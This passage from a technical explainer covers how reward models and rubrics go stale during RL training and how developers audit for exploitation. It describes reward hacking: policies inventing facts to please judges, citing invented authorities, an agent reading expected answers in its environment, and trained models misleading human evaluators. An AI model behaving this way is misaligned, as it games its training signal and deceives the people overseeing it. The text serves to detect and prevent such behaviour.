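RACE trains the policy until, on a running average, about 40% of groups have high scores with little variation. It adjusts this threshold during training. It then trains the model to write rubrics. The model writes eight candidate rubrics for each stored prompt, and those that widen the gap between the two stored responses earn more reward. Policy training resumes when that reward stops rising.

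After 500 policy updates, the policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. Policies trained with static rubrics averaged between 70.1 and 71.1. A method that switched between policy and rubric training every 50 steps averaged 71.3, barely better than the best result with static rubrics. When Chen and colleagues put RACE on a fixed schedule, its average also fell to 71.3. The comparison with other methods is less controlled because they took those figures from earlier reports. Most of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about open-ended writing, where developers most need rubrics.

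RACE limited saturation but didn't eliminate it. In 24.5% of groups, all eight responses still received the same score. In nearly all of these groups, every response scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the policy was meeting the new criteria about as fast as the model wrote them.

### Revising how criteria become a score

Adding a correct criterion to a rubric may not change which reply training favours. Suppose the shop's rubric has nine criteria, and a fabricated reply averages 0.9 while an honest, plain reply averages 0.75. The shop adds a tenth criterion, on invented facts, which the fabricated reply fails and the honest one passes. The averages become 0.81 and 0.775, so training still favours the fabricated reply. If the shop instead halves the nine-criterion average of any reply that invents facts, the fabricated reply drops to 0.45 and the honest one stays at 0.75.

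EvoRS can revise the scoring method as well as the criteria. Its developers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on writing and role-play for 120 steps. A local language model scored the responses, and GPT-5.4 acted as the designer of the scoring system. The update loop works as follows:

1. The current scoring system scores the policy's responses for five training steps without changing.
2. The designer reads recent responses and the breakdown of their scores. It looks for rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted, new behaviour that the criteria miss, and scores that no longer separate responses.
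3. It proposes several small changes, such as rewording a criterion, adding a checklist or penalty, or altering a weight.
4. The current system and each proposed version score the same recent responses.
5. A proposal replaces the current system only if it corrects the fault without spoiling the scores of good responses or flattening the differences between them. Otherwise the current system stays.
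6. The designer's log records the accepted and rejected proposals for the next round.

At step 25 of one writing run, the designer found that responses to the same request got similar scores and that some contained unfilled placeholders and unsupported detail. It tightened three of the six criteria. On 48 recent responses, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073. The increase is small, but the designer could revise the criteria more than 20 times in a run.

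The table compares average quality scores from three other language models.

| Scoring system during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Evolving rubrics from *DR Tulu* | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS, revising only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| EvoRS, final system used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |

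The differences are small in writing, but in role-play the fixed rubric left the model slightly worse than before training, while full EvoRS improved it by nearly five points. In a blind audit, 13.8% of the writing from the fixed-rubric policy used known tricks for gaming a judge, such as citing invented authorities, compared with 7.7% for the starting model and 6.5% for EvoRS.

The fifth row is the most informative because it shows that the last scoring system, when used for the whole run, did little better than the simple fixed rubric, even though it contained everything the designer had learned. Either different stages of training needed different criteria, or 120 steps were enough for the policy to exploit even the improved system. Both explanations favour revising the system during training. The result for *DR Tulu*'s method is less informative because its developers designed it for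 research questions, not role-play.

Three language models did all the scoring in this table, and one of them came from the same company as the designer. The scorers could share some of the designer's biases, although all three ranked EvoRS first.

The gains came with slower training. A training step on the writing task took 801 seconds on average, compared with 511 with the fixed rubric. The designer accounted for only about 48 of the 290 extra seconds. The rest probably came mostly from running a more elaborate scoring system on every response.

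### Correcting the judge with task outcomes

The designer in EvoRS has only its own reading of the responses to go on. Where a program can check whether a task succeeded, the result can correct the judge. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, do this for agents that take many steps to complete a task. The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A reward model also judges each step three times, giving 1 or −1 each time. The score for a step is

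step score = outcome + average of the three verdicts

The policy trains on this score. The reward model trains at the same time, and its reward for each verdict is the step score multiplied by the verdict.

Suppose the shop's assistant tries to issue a refund through the shop's software and fails. Two of the three verdicts on one step are favourable, so their average is 1/3 and the step score is −0.67. Each favourable verdict receives a reward of −0.67 and the unfavourable one receives 0.67, which pushes the reward model towards disapproval. If all three verdicts were favourable, they would receive the same reward and the reward model would learn nothing from that step. The outcome corrects the reward model only where its verdicts disagree. It can also lower the score of a sensible step because of a later mistake.

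The policy completed 51.1% of tasks in a text-based household game when trained with a fixed reward model and 55.6% with an updated one. On tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 48.3% and 49.6%. With 140 game tasks and 230 computer tasks, the standard errors are about 4 and 3 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. However, updating the reward model helped in all seven comparisons, which included unfamiliar tasks and coding. The reward model's accuracy at judging single steps also rose, from 47.0% to 52.4% in the game and from 86.0% to 88.7% on the computer tasks.

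While training Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, Moonshot AI kept updating the critic that compares the model's open-ended responses, using the current policy's responses to tasks with checkable answers. This ties part of the critic's training to facts. It can't show that the critic judges tone or tact correctly, because no program can check those.

### When the judge and policy drift together

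Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a judge and a policy may adapt to each other so closely that both settle on a shortcut. The judge is then up to date and the scores look good, but neither reflects what people want.

RACE shows how this could begin. Suppose its rubric gives 0.92 to a May reply with an invented delivery date and 0.88 to an honest one. The scores are close and the replies differ, so RACE stores the pair for rubric training. Each candidate rubric then earns

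reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

where a gap is the score of the reply that was ahead minus the score of the other. A rubric that puts the invented date ahead by 0.05 earns the maximum of 1. A rubric that puts the honest reply ahead by 0.05 earns −1. Rubric training thus punishes the correction, and the wider gap then gives the policy a stronger reason to invent dates.

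The old order must have been right often enough in the published experiments, since the policy improved on questions with checkable answers. RACE's rubrics also scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of responses with known quality, against 46.0 for the rubrics trained on a fixed schedule. But the method restores differences between scores without checking that the better responses get the higher scores. It is safest where the original rubric was roughly right and had only become too easy.

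The risk is greater when the same model writes and judges the answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines a loop in which a model writes answers, judges them without seeing a correct answer, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. Suppose half of the model's answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training teaches it to write more persuasively, it might then accept 98% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. The acceptance rate would rise to 90% while accuracy stayed at 50%, and a developer who saw only the judge's verdicts couldn't tell this from real improvement.

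### Comparing scores from different versions

Once a judge has changed, its old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Suppose the shop's replies average 0.85 at step 50, and the shop then introduces a stricter rubric that gives the same replies 0.70. By step 100, the average under the new rubric is 0.80. The training reward chart shows a drop of 0.05, although the replies have improved by 0.10 when both sets are scored with the new rubric. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest reward would choose step 50. A more lenient rubric would make a policy that had stopped improving appear to be improving.

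The shop can avoid this by saving a sample of replies at every revision and scoring it with both versions of the rubric. EvoRS does this with recent responses when it chooses between proposals. To compare distant checkpoints, the shop would also need to keep older samples and score them all with one version. The two versions might still rank the checkpoints differently, and someone would then have to decide which is closer to what the shop wants.

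Changing the judge or rubric during training also makes the training harder to audit. With a frozen reward model, an auditor can reproduce any score by rerunning one saved model. RACE writes a rubric for each of 64 prompts at every policy update, or 32,000 rubrics over 500 updates. To explain one score, the auditor needs the rubric used at the time, the judge's exact version and the judge's prompt. A revision proposed by a hosted model is even harder to reproduce, because the provider may change or withdraw that model. Developers should save each rubric and the evidence for each change, including changes they rejected.

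### Anchors outside the loop

The remedy for joint drift is evidence that neither the judge nor the policy can influence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses a hidden anchor, a check of each final answer against an independent set of solutions. The anchor never appears in a prompt, and neither the judge nor the policy trains on it. The paper tracks the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the accuracy measured by the anchor, which grows from 10 percentage points to 40 in the example above.

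Customer messages have no answer key, so the shop would need people to label an anchor set. Staff could compare 200 pairs of replies, and the shop could then test every version of the judge against their choices. If the judge agreed with staff on 80% of pairs, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, so a fall to 65% after a revision would be a clear reason to go back to the previous version.

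The shop shouldn't also use these pairs to choose the best version. If it tried 24 equally good judges whose errors were independent, the winner would appear about 5.5 points better than it was. This kind of error can be large. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people far less often outside the files used to tune it. The same study describes an agent in a self-improvement loop that found and read the expected answers in its environment, so the labels also need to be stored where the policy can't access them.

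An anchor set is itself stored feedback, and it can miss the behaviour that matters. If it contains no refund promises, a judge could keep its 80% while rewarding every false promise the assistant makes. The shop should keep the original pairs so that it can compare versions over time. It should also have staff add pairs from the current policy, and report the results for the two groups separately.

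A high score on a fixed set doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a good policy. Chen and colleagues compared their rubrics with a conventional reward model that scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, far above the rubrics' 49.2. The policy trained with that reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, the lowest of all the methods they compared.

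## Checking whether a model is exploiting an outdated signal

A policy exploits a judge when training raises the judge's score without improving the responses. This can happen even if the judge agrees with people on a fixed set of pairs, so developers also need to check what the policy currently writes. Checks that need no new labels can run at every checkpoint, but they can only raise suspicion. New human labels cost more but give much stronger evidence. Developers should schedule some in advance, because the label-free checks can all miss serious exploitation.

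### Trends in the responses

Training software can record the average length of responses, the variety among responses to the same prompt, and the KL divergence from the starting model with almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues describe exploiting surface features as the most common kind of reward hacking, with padding, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting tricks as typical examples. Some of these show up in simple counts. If the shop's replies double in length while their scores rise, someone should read a few dozen of them.

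These trends miss changes in content that don't affect form. For example, inventing a delivery date doesn't make a reply longer than giving a real one. The trends also give false alarms, since longer replies may be better.

A slightly more informative check compares the scores of current responses with those of the labelled ones. Early in their work on weekly retraining, Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness scores for current responses were in the upper tail of the scores in the labelled data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

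After six rounds of training against the March reward model, 73% of the shop's replies score 1.46, a score that only 1% of the labelled March replies reached. The check would catch the drift towards fabrication, but replies that had greatly improved would also score higher than almost anything in the labelled data. High scores mean that the reward model has few labels in that range, so people still have to check whether its scores there are right.

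### A second judge fitted to held-out labels

A developer can also divide the labels and keep half of them away from training:

1. Split the labelled pairs at random into two halves, keeping pairs from the same conversation together.
2. Fit a training judge to one half and a test judge to the other.
3. Subtract from each judge's scores its average on one fixed set of responses, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.
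4. Train the policy against the training judge only, and score its responses with both.

Bai and colleagues trained policies against one reward model and checked them with another, using reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the one used for testing. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest.

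Splitting the labels lowers accuracy only slightly if there are plenty of them. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data implies that halving the number of labels lowers a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

This check can miss errors that the two judges share, as Bai and colleagues warn. In the earlier example, a judge scored 16 equally good replies and overrated the winner by about 1.8 on average. If half the variance of its errors comes from causes that also affect the test judge, such as the model's design or the labellers' habits, the test judge will overrate the same reply by about 0.9, and the gap between their scores will be only half of the first judge's error.

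Staleness mostly affects both judges in the same way, as it did the members of the ensembles described earlier. If the shop split its March pairs between the two judges, both would reward fabrication. Suppose the test judge awards 0.70 points per level of detail. After six rounds, its average score would be 1.20, close to the training judge's 1.26, while the true average would have fallen to −1.19. A widening gap between the judges' scores is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the model isn't exploiting an outdated signal.

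### Disagreement among different judges

Judges that differ more are less likely to share errors. A developer could add a reward model built on another language model, one trained on labels from another source, or a prompted model that can look things up. Some disagreement between judges is normal, so the useful measure is how much it has grown since training began.

Even very different judges may favour the same kind of bad answer. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose correctly in 86% of them, but in three comparisons it was confidently wrong, preferring a polished answer with subtle errors to an honest admission of ignorance. A second judge that rewards polish would probably make the same mistakes.

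Disagreement between the judges also helps decide which pairs people should review, as long as they review a random sample too. Suppose the shop's two judges choose the same reply in 80% of pairs and are both wrong in a tenth of those. In the other 20%, the training judge is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 18%. If staff labelled only the disputed pairs, they would estimate the rate at 50% and miss the 44% of its errors that both judges make.

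### New human labels on current responses

People can compare responses from different checkpoints, and the developer can then see whether their choices match the improvement that the judge's scores predict. Bai and colleagues did this for their final policies and found that the reward model greatly overestimated how much people would prefer the later checkpoints. To find out why, they put four estimates of the improvement on the same scale:

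1. The reward model's average score for single replies that each checkpoint wrote at the end of stored conversations.
2. Its average score for the replies in live conversations between crowdworkers and the checkpoints.
3. The improvement implied if the reward model, and not the crowdworkers, had chosen the better reply at each turn of those live conversations.
4. The improvement implied by the crowdworkers' own choices.

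Much of the overestimate disappeared between the first and second estimates, neither of which used human choices. Other models had written the earlier turns of the stored conversations, whereas the checkpoints under test had written those of the live conversations. Switching from scores to choices, between the second and third estimates, made no significant difference. The gap between the third and fourth estimates is the part of the overestimate that comes from the reward model and people choosing differently on the same text.

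A developer who looked only at the first and last estimates would have attributed the whole gap to the judge. Refitting the judge to single replies would then have left much of the gap in place. The shop should likewise audit whole conversations with the May assistant, since an early bad answer may change everything the customer writes afterwards.

### An audit, worked through

Suppose the shop's judge agreed with staff on 75% of 400 March pairs that had played no part in fitting it. In May, staff label 400 pairs of current replies, and the judge agrees with them on 65%. The standard error of a share p measured on n pairs is

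√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which gives 2.2 percentage points for March and 2.4 for May. The standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.4²), or about 3.2 points. The drop is therefore 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would turn up about once in 500 audits.

That calculation treats every pair as independent. If the shop took four pairs from each conversation, and the judge's successes within a conversation were correlated at 0.2, the standard error would rise to about 4.1 points and the interval would run from 2 to 18. The drop would probably still be real, but its size would be less certain.

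A real drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. On held-out comparisons, Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate for the original model's responses, 70% for responses selected by an early reward model, and 67% for responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They had trained it on labels of all three kinds, though fewer of the last, so old labels can't explain the decline. They attribute it to better responses being harder to tell apart.

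The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large this effect can be. If the true scores of two replies differ by 1.5, people choose the better one 82% of the time. If training improves both replies and the difference shrinks to 0.8, they choose it 69% of the time. Even if a judge always picked the better reply, its agreement with people would fall by 13 percentage points.

To separate the two explanations, the shop can have a second member of staff label the same pairs independently. Let A be the share of pairs on which the two people agree. The best possible judge always picks the reply that most staff would choose. Its agreement with one randomly chosen member of staff must lie between

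A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Suppose staff agreed with each other on 77% of the March pairs and 67% of the May pairs. The best possible judge would have scored between 77% and 87% in March, and between 67% and 79% in May. The shop's judge scored 2 points below the bottom of the range both times, so harder pairs could explain the whole drop. If staff had instead agreed on 77% of the May pairs, the judge would have scored at least 12 points below the best possible judge that month, and the shop should attribute the drop to the judge.

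Low agreement between people is common. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, and their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Some human labels may hardly reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The shop can check how consistent its labellers are by showing each person a few pairs twice, some days apart.

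The next check is whether the judge's errors lean in one direction. The judge disagreed with staff on 100 of the March pairs and 140 of the May pairs. Suppose it picked the more detailed reply in 54 of the March disagreements and 98 of the May ones. If the judge favoured detail as much as staff do, the disagreements would split evenly, apart from chance. The March split is consistent with that, but the May split is 4.7 standard errors away from it. Harder pairs alone would not push the errors in one direction, so this points to a bias that training has been exploiting. The shop should decide which features to test before looking at the labels, because among dozens of features a few will look lopsided by chance.

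Comparing replies over time gives the most direct evidence. The shop could have staff compare May replies with March replies to the same messages. The judge's scores might predict that the May replies will win 75% of the time. If staff choose them in only 48% of 200 comparisons, with a standard error of 3.5 points, the higher scores have brought no improvement that staff can see.

### When people are misled too

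Human labels can be biased in the same direction as the judge. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. A person who spends a minute on each pair will miss many false statements, and training against a judge fitted to such labels rewards responses whose faults are hard to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Programs earned reward for passing the two easiest tests. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer,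 and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. All figures are percentages.

| Task | False positives before training | After | All evaluation errors before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
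| Questions, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Evaluators approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 points more often, but it was hardly more correct. They spent as long on it as on the original models' output, or slightly longer, so they weren't making less effort. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. A probe that detected deliberately planted flaws nearly perfectly did little better than chance on these errors.

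Later work casts doubt on how much of this would arise from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's code and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The policy saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by learning to sound correct. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

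They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they used the newer model but kept the old restrictions on the passages, accuracy was barely above chance, but it no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that people with little time can't check long documents either, and that cutting text short is common in training software.

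The dispute is mainly about how often normal training has this effect. The human results are still a warning for auditors, because the evaluators accepted the wrong answers even with the full passage in front of them. The shop's situation is similar to the disputed set-up, since its reward model can't see the courier's records. Wen and colleagues also found that a policy rewarded for correctness misled evaluators far less often, so giving the judge the facts will probably help more than telling staff to be careful.

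The shop also needs a small sample of slow checks. Someone could take 100 replies that staff approved in March and 100 from May, and look up every factual claim. If 10 of the March replies and 25 of the May replies contain a false claim, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. Staff approval would then overstate the assistant's quality more than it did in March, and collecting more of the ordinary labels would repeat the mistake.

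### Safety tests run on an earlier checkpoint

A safety test result is also stored feedback, because it describes the checkpoint that was tested. If a model fails none of 300 test prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1%. Further training can make that figure wrong, even when the training labels favour safe behaviour, as in the refusal experiments described earlier. Rerunning the same 300 prompts takes little compute, and if the failure rate had risen to 2%, the rerun would almost certainly show at least one failure.

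The published safety frameworks of large developers don't tie their main risk analyses to every change in a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, requires a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. The report must include test results for each model it covers, though it can analyse similar models together. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two cases:

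- It publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both cases depend on Anthropic's own judgment that the change is significant, which requires some testing. A released model that became less safe without becoming more capable would not fall under the first case. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, with new releases, so it has occasion to test models outside the policy's timetable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

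OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These conditions come closer to addressing staleness because they cover both later training and new tools, which can make a model riskier even if its weights stay the same.

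Small changes also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview says that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Someone who copied an old figure into a new comparison could mistake an update to the old model for a difference between the two models.

Rerunning the old tests is not always enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Like the shop's March pairs, the old tests were out of date because they covered what earlier models did.

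A sensible minimum is to rerun automated safety tests on the exact checkpoint the developer intends to release, with the tools and instructions it will have when deployed. Experts can then run slower tests when those results change, when the model gains new abilities or access, or when people see behaviour that no test covers.

### Continue, renew or roll back

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes the bad behaviour that later training added, but it leaves the judge as it was, so training the restored policy in the same way will probably bring the behaviour back. If developers instead renew the signal, by collecting new labels or correcting the judge, the behaviour remains in the current policy until new training removes it, so serious exploitation usually requires both remedies.

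| What the checks show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, and people prefer current responses to earlier ones | Training is working | Continue, and set a date for the next human check |
| The judge agrees with people less often, people agree with each other less by a similar amount, and the errors have no common direction | Responses have become harder to tell apart | Continue cautiously, with more people labelling each pair |
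| The training judge's scores pull away from a test judge's, and there are no new human labels | The policy may be exploiting errors peculiar to the training judge | Pause and have people label current responses |
| The judge agrees with people less often, people still agree with each other, and they like current responses at least as much as earlier ones | The judge is out of date but has done little harm so far | Pause, renew the signal, then continue |
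| Scores rise, but people prefer an earlier checkpoint | The policy is exploiting the judge | Roll back to the checkpoint people prefer, and renew the signal before training again |
| People approve of the responses, but slow checks find more false claims than before | The policy is misleading people as well as the judge | Roll back, and give the judge and the labellers access to the facts |
| Safety results come from an earlier checkpoint | The results may not describe the current model | Hold the release and rerun the tests; roll back if the new results are unacceptable |
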